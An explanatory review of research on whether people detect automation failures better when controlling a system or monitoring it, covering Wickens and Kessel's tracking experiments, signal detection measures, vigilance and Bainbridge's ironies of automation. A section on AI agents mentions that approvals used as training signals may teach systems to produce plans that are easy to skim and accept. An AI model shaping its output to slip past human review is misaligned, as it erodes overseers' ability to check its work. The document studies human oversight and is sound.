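# Passive monitoring versus active control and the detection of automation failures

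## What it means to monitor a system rather than control it

A person in charge of a machine can control it actively or monitor it passively. Under active control, which researchers often call manual mode, the person makes the inputs that steer the system and sees their effects. Under passive monitoring, or automatic mode, automation makes the inputs while the person watches and must notice if something goes wrong. Since about the 1960s, automation has moved pilots, ships' officers, power-station operators and, more recently, drivers from controlling towards monitoring.

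The person stays to monitor the automation because it sometimes fails. An automation failure is any case in which the automation, or the system it controls, stops behaving as it should, with or without a warning. Such failures are rare, but a late response to one in an aircraft can kill everyone on board. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, the aviation researchers Wickens and Kessel (1977) therefore proposed that designers deciding whether a pilot should fly by hand or supervise an autopilot ask in which role the pilot notices malfunctions better.

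### The control loop and the internal model

A sailor steering a small boat on a compass course sees the bow drift left, moves the tiller, feels the water push back, watches the bow return and eases off. Engineers call this cycle of action, effect and correction a control loop. When the sailor switches on the autopilot, the loop still runs, but a motor moves the tiller. The sailor can see the compass and the bow but no longer steers. Someone in this position is out of the loop, meaning they are removed from this cycle and so less aware of the system's state.

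Merat and colleagues (2019), in *The Out of the Loop Concept*, classify drivers of automated cars by whether they physically control the car and how closely they monitor the situation. They add a middle position, "on the loop", between in and out of the loop. An attentive sailor beside a working autopilot is on the loop, while a sailor asleep below is out of it. Earlier researchers generally called both out of the loop.

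After a few hours at the tiller, the sailor knows roughly how far the bow will swing for a given push. This learned expectation of how a system responds to input is called an internal model. Wickens and Kessel treat it as one of two things a person needs to detect a failure. It must include how much the system's normal behaviour varies. The other is a source of information about what the system is doing now. This information is noisy, so the person gathers it over time and reports a failure once the mismatch with the internal model is large enough. Waiting longer helps only up to a point, because the internal model eventually starts to adjust to the altered system and the fault begins to look normal.

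Internal models also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, lists several, drawn from the engineers Veldhuyzen and Stassen. The model may have the wrong structure, or the right structure with the wrong numbers. People perceive the system with limited precision, and they often don't know exactly what disturbances are acting on it. A sailor who doesn't know about the local tidal stream may blame the autopilot for a drift that the water caused.

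Wickens and Kessel saw two reasons why a controller might detect failures better than a monitor. First, controllers know their own inputs. If the bow swings while the sailor holds the tiller still, something other than the sailor moved it. A monitor who sees the same swing cannot easily tell a correction by the autopilot from a gust of wind, so the monitor has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal and can miss a small fault within it. Second, controllers have proprioceptive cues, which are information from their own muscles and joints about the movements they make and the forces they apply. If weed fouls the rudder, the sailor's arm has to work differently. Even an electronic joystick that transmits no force from the system can provide these cues, because a person who compensates for a change moves the stick in a new way and can feel the difference.

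But compensation can also hide the fault, because if the sailor adjusts quickly and completely, the boat stays on course and the compass reading looks normal. The sailor can then notice the fault only by feeling it in the arm, and people tend to be less sensitive to muscle sense than to sight when the two conflict. Wickens and Kessel mention an earlier researcher's informal observation of people who adapted successfully to a change without noticing it. An autopilot that does not adapt leaves the error visible. Steering also takes attention that a monitor could use to look for faults. Because there were arguments on both sides, Wickens and Kessel did not think theory alone could settle which role is better.

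### Noticing a fault is only the beginning

Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, uses a division that Curry and Gai made in 1976 between noticing a failure (detection), working out what it is (diagnosis) and correcting it (recovery).

Detection, diagnosis and recovery do not always occur together. A sailor may notice at once that the boat is wandering off course and then spend ten minutes dismantling a working compass. A loud alarm ensures detection but may not help with diagnosis. Recovery sometimes works without diagnosis, since switching off the autopilot and steering by hand gets around any fault in the autopilot, though not a jammed rudder. An experiment in which people press a button when they suspect a failure therefore measures only detection, and a good score is not evidence that they could have explained the fault or dealt with it.

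Situation awareness is a broader idea, and it applies even when nothing has failed. *Situational Awareness*, an explanatory page from the engineering association IEEE, credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. The definition has three parts: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A sailor with good situation awareness sees that the heading is ten degrees off, understands that the boat is now closing on the shore, and expects to reach the shoal in a quarter of an hour. Another sailor might detect the wrong heading without understanding that the boat is closing on the shore or expecting to reach the shoal.

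### How researchers score detection

The most obvious measure is detection latency, the time between the start of a failure and the person's report of it. Latency alone can be misleading, because someone who reports a failure every few seconds will have a very short latency but be useless as a monitor.

Researchers also measure how accurately people detect failures. The hit rate is the share of failures that a person reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free intervals in which the person reports a failure. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for analyzing these rates, uses both to separate how well a person can tell a failure from normal operation (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person needs before reporting one (the criterion).

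In an example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer reports a signal on 47 of 60 trials that contain one, a hit rate of 0.78, and on 21 of 60 trials that don't, a false-alarm rate of 0.35. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to its position on a standard bell curve: 0.784 − (−0.385) = 1.169. If the observer became more willing to say "yes", both rates would rise and d′ would stay the same.

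The criterion should depend on how common signals are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who has reason to demand strong evidence because bombs are very rare, but also has reason to act on weak evidence because missing one would be a catastrophe. Someone watching a reliable autopilot faces much the same conflict.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The area under it summarises sensitivity in one number, which is 0.5 for a person who guesses and 1.0 for a perfect detector. Landy shows that, under the theory's assumptions, this area equals the share of correct answers an observer would give when shown two displays and asked which one contains the signal. For the observer with a d′ of 1.169, the area is about 0.80.

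This analysis assumes separate trials, but watching an autopilot is continuous, so Wickens and Kessel had to decide what counted as a hit or a false alarm. In pretests, the response rate peaked about three seconds after a failure and settled to a steady background level by six seconds. They therefore counted any report within six seconds of a failure as a hit, and divided the rest of the session into six-second intervals for counting false alarms. They used published tables to convert each pair of hit and false-alarm rates into an area. The choice of window matters because a report seven seconds after a failure counts as a false alarm under this rule.

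Latency and accuracy also have to be read together. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the now dominant account of why. People gradually collect noisy evidence and respond when the total crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives the noise more time to average out, so responses are slower but more often right. Suppose one sailor reports faults after three seconds and another takes five but raises half as many false alarms. Their speeds alone don't show which is the better monitor, since the slower sailor may want more evidence before responding. One person is clearly better only if they are faster and at least as accurate, or more accurate and at least as fast.

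Wickens and Kessel plotted accuracy against latency on one graph. Becoming faster and more accurate is a real improvement, but becoming slower and more accurate may only reflect a change in the threshold for reporting a failure. Average latency can also mislead because it leaves out failures that nobody reports, so a person who misses all the hard cases can look quick.

### What long watching does

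Monitoring is also tiring, and people tend to miss more signals as time passes. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step.

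*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that in Mackworth's studies a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention did not.

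Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity over time or become stricter about what they report. By 1963 there were studies on both sides. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in these tasks make almost no false alarms. If someone with hardly any false alarms becomes stricter, only the hit rate has room to fall, so the calculated sensitivity falls even though the person's actual sensitivity hasn't changed. In their experiment, people watched for words that named four-legged animals, and some near misses, words for creatures without four legs, were added to draw out more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with the near misses, the stricter criterion remained and the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

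Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think it goes too far to rule out a loss of sensitivity in all cases. The same near-zero false-alarm rates found in clock-watching can easily occur in studies of automation monitoring, because good automation rarely fails and the people monitoring it rarely raise false alarms. Researchers can change the task to produce more false alarms, but that makes it less like the job they want to understand.

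### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do monitors notice failures as well as controllers?" is really three questions, and no single experiment answers them all.

The easiest question to test is whether controlling a system helps people detect failures while they are doing it. Researchers put the same people in both roles, vary the order, and give them the same kinds of failure. The autopilot must steer about as well as the person does, or the two roles will differ in what is on the screen. A few sessions are enough. Such an experiment cannot show what practice contributes, because everybody has practised both roles. Short trials also reveal little about the vigilance decrement, which usually takes longer to develop.

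The training effect concerns whether controlling a system makes someone better at monitoring it later. Researchers can't test this by comparing the same people in both conditions, because nobody can unlearn what they learned while controlling the system. They need one group that practises controlling and another that spends the same amount of time monitoring, and they must then give both groups the same monitoring test. If the practice times differ, any advantage might come from longer exposure to the system. A test given directly after practice cannot show whether the benefit lasts a month.

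The retention effect is the possible erosion of manual skill through long periods of monitoring. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which sets in within a single watch and which a break can relieve. To study the retention effect, researchers need to test the manual performance of skilled people who have spent months or years working with automation. Ideally, they would randomly assign some people to keep working manually. More often, they have to compare people whose amount of recent practice happens to differ, and who may also differ in age, experience or enthusiasm. Testing the same people before and after a period of automated work avoids that problem, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate the effect of automation from that of other changes over the same period.

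Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that monitors need the skills that automation takes away. Her argument requires both that these skills fade and that monitoring depends on them. Evidence that skills fade would not alone show that automation produces bad monitors. Pilots might lose some manual flying skill and still spot faults just as well, if spotting faults does not depend on that skill.

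## Bainbridge's argument that monitors need the skills automation takes away

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow at their proper values. Bainbridge objected to what she called the classic approach to automation, in which designers automate all they can and leave a person responsible for abnormal conditions.

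Designers take this approach because they regard operators as unreliable and inefficient. Bainbridge saw two ironies in that. First, designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she said that people who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Second, designers who try to get rid of the operator still leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate.

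Bainbridge wrote her argument as continuous prose. As numbered premises, with the conclusions marked by "therefore", it runs like this:

1. Automation leaves the operator two jobs: monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Manual skill fades without use.
3. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
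4. Therefore an operator who has only been monitoring is likely to take over badly.
5. Knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through use with feedback, and people retrieve it easily only if they use it often.
6. Good decisions also need a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build.
7. Therefore a monitor will struggle to diagnose a fault and choose a response quickly.
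8. Nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
9. Nobody can check, in real time, a computer that makes decisions faster and better than people do.
10. Therefore a monitor cannot do the first job properly either.
11. Therefore automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone inside the control loop.

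Bainbridge called the last step a paradox.

### Skills that fade without use

Bainbridge's evidence on manual skill came from studies in a 1974 book edited by Edwards and Lees, in which operators moved a process from one level to another. Experienced operators took very few actions, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung back and forth around the target.

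Bainbridge thought that disuse particularly damages an operator's gain and timing. Gain is the size of the correction an operator makes for a given error. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too cold and each turn of a steam valve warms it by 5 degrees, so it needs two turns. An operator who remembers each turn as worth only 2.5 degrees makes four turns, and the tank ends up 10 degrees too hot. Four turns back make it 10 degrees too cold again. Bad timing has a similar effect, because an operator who doesn't wait for the first correction to show up on the dial corrects the same error twice.

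Operators who are out of practice therefore have to wait and see what each action does. If the reading then looks strange, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the action. Losing manual skill makes diagnosis harder as well as recovery, and it adds to the workload because operators must correct their own mistakes while the plant is malfunctioning.

Bainbridge's argument depends on experts becoming like beginners again when they stop practising. The studies she cited only compare beginners with experts, and she gave no data on skill retention. Later research on airline pilots suggests that without practice, manual control skills decline less than the thinking skills that go with them.

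Operators need knowledge of the plant to devise a response to a fault that nobody foresaw, and Bainbridge made two claims about this knowledge. She first claimed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and supported this only by reminding readers how little they remember of old school subjects. She also claimed that such knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. She expected operators who had learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. She cited no data for either claim.

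Bainbridge's second claim, about the training effect, explains her worry about later generations of operators. In 1983 former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants, and she reported "some concern" that the automation was "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have run a plant by hand. If she was right, an automated plant's early safety record is a poor guide to its future safety, because its later monitors may be less skilled than its first.

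Bainbridge used the term working storage for the operator's picture of the plant's current state, which is different from both kinds of skill. Drawing on her own earlier research, she described it as containing few raw readings and consisting mostly of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and expects to use, such as that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and the next batch should wait until then. This picture takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process, but gave no figures on how common this was. Working storage concerns the momentary effect of not controlling the plant, since even a very skilled operator lacks it after an hour away from the controls and past practice cannot supply it.

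### Why an unskilled monitor is not enough

Bainbridge objected to having an unskilled person watch for faults and call a supervisor, because the supervisor would be out of practice too and people are bad at monitoring.

Bainbridge's best-supported premise is that people are poor at monitoring for unlikely abnormalities. Norman Mackworth's vigilance research supports it, but she overstated it when she called such monitoring "humanly impossible". Accuracy in his Clock Test declined during a watch but did not collapse. Failures of good automation are much rarer than the signals in his tests, though, so people monitoring real systems might do worse.

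The vigilance research also compares people early and late in a watch, not monitors with controllers, so it does not establish the momentary effect of monitoring rather than controlling. Bainbridge thought that controllers notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be as bad as monitors at noticing changes in other variables. She cited no source for this, and she did not mention Wickens and Kessel's experiments, which had compared the two roles directly.

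Because people are poor at monitoring, Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to detect problems for them. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

Bainbridge's argument about checking the computer rests on reasoning rather than data. If designers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more precise criteria. The operator can't keep up and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting its results.

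This argument is strongest where a wrong answer looks much like a right one. It applies less to a sailor using an autopilot, who can't check every movement of the tiller but can see that the boat is heading for the rocks. The argument is also separate from the three questions about practice, because it applies equally to the most and least skilled monitors.

Bainbridge's case for manual practice is mostly about diagnosis and recovery, and it gives little support to the idea that people need practice at controlling in order to notice faults. She did say that a monitor must know what correct behaviour looks like, for example when a temperature has to follow a set path over time, but she thought special training or displays could provide this knowledge.

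### Her remedies

To preserve manual skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, operators already switched to manual at night unless managers were there. If managers found hands-on periods laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulator practice instead. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

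Practice does not restore the operator's knowledge of the plant's current state, so Bainbridge also looked for ways to gain time. She recommended automatic shutdown after a failure if shutting down is cheap and simple. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. With less time, thoroughly drilled responses may keep the plant stable while the operator thinks. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

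To help operators notice faults, Bainbridge recommended alarms, and if necessary "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing red lights cause confusion. She also wanted automation to "fail obviously". An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller can no longer cope, as autopilots sometimes do, so she wanted the automation to report unusual movements as well. She rejected making computers fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting them.

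These remedies are most needed where automation works best. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get regular practice at controlling the plant and thinking about it, but those whose system rarely needs help get almost none. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Accidents since 1983

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents, several of which he had helped investigate at the US National Transportation Safety Board.

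In one accident Strauch describes, a second mate on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* saw the automated steering making larger and larger turns, switched it off and steered by hand. His corrections made the turns worse, and the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation after a takeover. But the mate had come on watch only minutes earlier, and he didn't know that his captains had entered the wrong sea conditions and raised the steering limit. He lacked knowledge of the ship's current state, and nothing in Strauch's account shows that his steering had deteriorated through disuse.

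Alarms have limits too, because operators can misinterpret them. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded in the control room almost immediately. For more than 17 hours the controllers attributed them to a break in the flow caused by the terrain, and they twice ran the pumps, which pushed out more oil. The supervisors they called in accepted the same wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons spilled into a river.

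One airline did the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended, requiring its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraging even occasional manual flying. In 2013 one of its Boeing 777s crashed while landing at San Francisco. The pilots had not noticed that the automation was no longer controlling their speed. Strauch describes two earlier accidents, in 1984 and 2009, in which pilots also left speed control to the automation and failed to monitor it.

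He adds ironies of his own, including that automation can hide a lack of skill that was there from the start. In 1994 a Jetstream 41 airliner crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had twice failed a flight examination and then passed on the second attempt, and a colleague said that he usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. Someone who knew only about his recent habits might have concluded that the autopilot had eroded his skill. Researchers who compare pilots with different amounts of manual practice could make the same mistake if they don't know how skilled the pilots were to begin with.

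Strauch expects the ironies to persist as long as nobody can guarantee a failure-free system, because regulators and the public will insist on having a person involved. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, had also found that the ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable.

But Strauch reports that accidents have become less frequent. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the two most recent fatal ones had happened in 2013 and 2009. He partly credits systems that warn pilots about terrain and nearby aircraft, which are versions of Bainbridge's alarms. The accidents he discusses show that the problems she described occur, but not how often, because a failure that the crew catches in time rarely leads to an accident report.

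### An objection to the remedies

Bainbridge's field, human factors, studies how people work with machines. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept her ironies of automation but argue that the field's other solutions (training, procedures and design) also worsen the problems they address. They blame the habit of treating a person as an unreliable machine part whose variability engineers should suppress. In their view, systems work only because people vary what they do. They describe anaesthetic teams who had to rearrange a new monitoring display before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, which the designers had not planned for them to do.

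Hollnagel and Dekker also identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not discuss explicitly, the substitution principle, which holds that a machine can replace a person in one part of a task without changing anything else. They point out that this generally works only if the parts don't interact. Bainbridge's argument gives an example of why it fails, since a machine that takes over control of a valve also changes what the operator knows about the plant.

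Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism counts against drills that teach operators a fixed response to each known fault, because plants keep a person on hand mainly for faults that nobody predicted. But Bainbridge had made much the same point when she called for training in general strategies. Hollnagel and Dekker offer no data on whether practice at controlling makes people better monitors, so their objection does not weaken that part of her argument.

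### People who check the work of AI

Several researchers have applied Bainbridge's argument to artificial intelligence. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, concluded that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and added five more ironies, including the difficulty of understanding AI and seeing its limitations. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), a review of tools that produce text and code, identifies one problem as the tools generating more output than their users can properly evaluate.

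AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, often ask their users to approve actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users stop paying close attention to these requests and gradually lose the skills they need to judge them. They also describe a danger that Bainbridge did not discuss. Developers can use approvals as training signals, so careless approval may teach a system to produce plans that are easy to skim and accept.

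Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include regular work without AI, much like Bainbridge's hands-on periods, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planting errors is in tension with Bainbridge's warning about deliberate failures, although reviewers who know about the test have less reason to lose trust in the AI. Some of their evidence is weak, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, regard that study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and a published comment identified problems with its analysis.

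Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to examine how much human skill an organisation will choose to maintain. Staff and an automated checker both look for errors, for example in changes to software. Staff lose a fixed share of their skill in each period, and the organisation can pay for practice and training to replace it. The better the checker is, the fewer extra errors additional human skill will catch while the checker is working. The organisation therefore invests less in skill, even though in the model its managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of missed errors.

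In one simulation, the organisation with the best automated checker caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, compared with 86.8 percent for the organisation with the weakest. When the checkers failed after a long period of normal operation, the first organisation's staff caught 21.5 percent of errors and the second's caught 75.0 percent. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the most training, but in this model the organisation with the best automation has the least reason to pay for that training.

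Retraining people after the checker fails may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training starts to help only after four periods. To have enough skill through the third period after the failure, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the amount it needs.

Gan and Gan's model assumes that skill fades without practice, so it can't be evidence that this happens. They say no existing study isolates the effect of reduced practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided. Some regulators require practice anyway. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan would instead base the minimum amount of practice on the share of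 errors that people must be able to catch without help.

Margondai and colleagues are less sure that working with AI erodes skill. They separate the ability to decide what you want, which delegation would not obviously weaken, from the ability to check whether you got it, which probably needs practice. They consider the question open even for checking, because earlier technologies often did not erode skill. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills, and a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But neither finding closely tests Bainbridge's argument. Students with calculators still have to choose the calculation, and older people may give up technology because their minds are already failing.

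In *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics, the problem with monitoring starts before any skill has faded. People judge their own understanding badly, and the least competent judge it worst. A student who can recite a definition but can't use it may therefore be unable to tell whether an AI-generated proof applies it correctly. Checking an answer takes little skill when there is a quick test for it, but otherwise it takes nearly as much skill as doing the work. According to the paper, AI is most useful for tasks that lack a quick test, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments.

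## Tracking experiments: controllers noticed failures sooner than monitors

Laurence Young, an engineer at MIT, compared controllers with monitors in *On Adaptive Manual Control* (1969). He used a tracking task, in which a person moves a joystick to keep an error on a screen as small as possible. During a run, Young changed how the system responded to the joystick, and both controllers and monitors had to press a button when they noticed the change.

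Young put people in three roles. Active controllers steered for the whole run, and passive monitors watched an active controller's screen. A third group began by steering, but Young disconnected their joysticks without telling them and showed them an active controller's error instead of their own.

When the joystick switched from setting the system's speed to setting its acceleration, the active controllers noticed after 1.36 seconds, the people with disconnected joysticks after 1.56 seconds and the passive monitors after 5 seconds. When it switched the other way, the times were 1.23, 1.45 and 2.48 seconds. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, report that the monitors took two to five times as long as the controllers.

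The people with disconnected joysticks mistakenly believed they were controlling the system, yet they were almost as quick as the real controllers. Like the controllers, they had recent experience of steering. The gap Young found between controllers and monitors therefore combines the effect of being in control at the time with the training effect of having controlled the system earlier, and training may account for most of it. However, a joystick that had stopped working may also have put these people on the alert, which would have made them quicker to press the button.

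Young's monitors were also at a disadvantage because the person they watched adapted to the change, and each successful adjustment removed some of the error that the monitors needed to see.

When Wickens and Kessel began their work, they knew of only one other direct comparison, a simulated landing task in which Ephrath found that monitors did better. Ephrath's participants had more to do at once than Young's, so Wickens and Kessel varied role and workload separately to test whether workload explained the disagreement.

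### Why theory could not predict a winner

Their theory gave controllers a steadier internal model and more sources of information, and gave monitors a clearer visual signal and less work.

One explanation is that controllers have more sources of information about a fault than monitors do. A fault changes the relation between the controller's hand movements and the system's response, whether or not the controller adapts to it. The controller can also notice either unusual hand movements or a growing error, while a monitor has only the screen. If each sign gave an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fault, a controller would notice 75 percent of faults and a monitor 50 percent.

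That calculation assumes that people read every sign equally well, which Wickens and Kessel doubted. In a later paper, *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens added that a controller can test a suspicion by moving the stick and watching the result.

They also expected extra work to erode the monitor's advantage in workload. When two tasks compete, people tend to neglect the easier one. Someone who is steering has to keep looking at the cursor, and so keeps collecting the evidence that would reveal a fault, whereas a monitor with something else to do can look away.

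### The experiment

Wickens and Kessel recruited five male students who were taking basic flight training at the University of Illinois. Each had to keep a cursor on a moving target on a small screen. The target's path combined two slow waves in each direction, one repeating every 20 seconds and the other every 12.5 seconds, so that people could partly predict it. A random disturbance also pushed the cursor, as gusts push an aircraft.

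The rule that connected the joystick to the cursor was:

(1 − a)/s + a/s²

Engineers write 1/s for a system that adds up its input over time and 1/s² for one that adds it up twice. With 1/s alone, the joystick's position sets the cursor's speed, so the cursor stops when the joystick returns to the centre. With 1/s² alone, the position sets the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor keeps moving until someone pushes the joystick the other way. The number *a* sets the mixture of the two. It was normally 0.3, which gave 70 percent of the weight to speed and 30 percent to acceleration. To simulate a failure, the computer suddenly raised *a* to 0.9, which gave 10 percent to speed and 90 percent to acceleration.

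If someone pushes the joystick one unit to the right and holds it there, the cursor's speed after *t* seconds, in suitable units, is (1 − *a*) + *at*, where *a* is 0.3 normally and 0.9 after a failure. Half a second after the push, the speed is 0.85 normally and 0.55 after a failure. After two seconds, it is 1.3 normally and 1.9 after a failure. If the person instead centres the joystick after one second, the cursor keeps drifting at 0.3 units per second normally and 0.9 after a failure. A failed cursor therefore starts slowly and then runs past its target. To keep it under control, a person has to move the joystick faster and start braking earlier.

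In the monitoring condition, an autopilot steered, correcting the error in proportion to its size after a short delay. It did not adapt to failures. The length of the delay determined how well the autopilot steered, so Wickens and Kessel adjusted the delay for each student until the autopilot's error matched the student's own.

When the students noticed a failure, they pulled a trigger on the joystick, which returned the system to normal over four seconds. Unreported failures ended after six seconds, the same limit the researchers used for counting hits. Failures began only when the error was small, because otherwise the cursor would have jumped and revealed the change.

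On some trials the students also had a side task. Another marker, at the bottom of the screen, drifted away from the centre unless they held it there with a finger control in their other hand. Without correction, its distance from the centre grew by a factor of about 1.6 every second in the easy version and about 2.7 in the difficult one. The researchers told the students to do this task as well as they could, so any drop in performance would appear in their tracking and failure detection.

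Each student practiced for two days and was then tested for three. They faced 30 failures in each of six conditions, in which they either controlled or monitored, with no side task, the easy one or the difficult one. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained about five failures, or roughly one every 30 seconds. Failures are far rarer in a real aircraft, and the trials were too short to produce much of a vigilance decrement. The experiment therefore tests how well alert people notice failures they know are coming.

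### Faster, but with more misses

All five students reported failures sooner when controlling than when monitoring, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But they were slightly more accurate as monitors. The table gives each student's hit and false-alarm rates without a side task, and an estimate of the area under the ROC curve.

| Student | Controlling: hits | False alarms | Area | Monitoring: hits | False alarms | Area |
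|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.W. | .406 | .071 | .80 | .733 | .130 | .88 |
| E.L. | .767 | .050 | .92 | .833 | .120 | .92 |
| R.S. | .467 | .270 | .67 | .533 | .280 | .71 |
| T.O. | .267 | .110 | .69 | .533 | .120 | .81 |
| M.A. | .500 | .075 | .83 | .833 | .058 | .94 |

The areas come from a standard formula that estimates the whole area from one pair of rates, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

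A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

For C.W., this is 0.5 + (0.335 × 1.335)/(4 × 0.406 × 0.929), or 0.796, as a controller and 0.5 + (0.603 × 1.603)/(4 × 0.733 × 0.870), or 0.879, as a monitor. C.W.'s d′ was also higher for monitoring (1.75) than for controlling (1.23). C.W. raised more false alarms as a monitor, but not nearly enough to explain the extra hits.

C.W. was therefore faster as a controller and more accurate as a monitor, so which role was better depends on how accuracy is weighed against speed. Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model* combines the two in a single score, ten times the area minus the latency in seconds. C.W.'s greater accuracy as a monitor adds 0.83 points to that score, so monitoring comes out ahead if it slowed the response by less than 0.83 seconds. If accuracy counted twice as much, the break-even point would be 1.66 seconds.

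They based the rate on how much the two measures varied in their data and called the units somewhat arbitrary. The rate doesn't account for the consequences of a late report or a missed failure. A pilot a few seconds from touchdown needs the early report, but when a fault grows slowly over several minutes, noticing it at all matters more.

"Slightly less accurate" also understates how many failures the controllers missed. Without a side task, the five students detected an average of 48 percent of failures when controlling and 69 percent when monitoring, with similar false-alarm rates of 12 and 14 percent. The controllers' quick detection times therefore cover only about half of the failures.

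However, missing a failure may do less harm when the person is controlling than when they are monitoring. Some controllers probably missed failures because they had already adjusted to them, and so had partly recovered. When a monitor misses a failure, the autopilot keeps steering badly. The controller's advantage lasts only as long as the adjustment works, and a pilot who has unknowingly adjusted to a worsening fault may notice it only when they can no longer compensate.

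Some later accounts leave out the controllers' loss of accuracy. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, written at the same university four years later, reports that the controllers in this study were both faster and more accurate. Kessel and Wickens, summarising their own earlier work, described controllers as faster and "only slightly less accurate".

### Extra work did not settle the disagreement

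Adding the side task made the students slower and less accurate at noticing failures, by about the same amount in both roles. A harder side task worsened their steering but had little clear effect on detection. Wickens and Kessel had expected extra work to impair monitors more than controllers. It did not, so workload could not explain why Young and Ephrath had reached opposite conclusions.

The students varied a great deal. With the difficult side task, M.A. caught 17 percent of failures when controlling and 75 percent when monitoring, but R.S. caught 57 percent when controlling and only 42 percent when monitoring. Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested three people for *The effects of participatory mode and task workload*, a conference paper that shares the report's title, and concluded that controllers' advantage grew as the workload increased. With three people, or even five, one unusual participant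 can decide whether such a pattern appears. The finding that all five students noticed failures faster as controllers is much more reliable.

### Where the controllers' speed came from

Wickens and Kessel suspected that controllers noticed failures sooner because they could feel themselves steering differently. The internal model was a less likely explanation in this experiment, because the same students took both roles and could use what they learned as controllers when they monitored. For the same reason, Wickens and Kessel thought the experiment might understate the controllers' advantage, and a later study with separate groups did find a larger gap.

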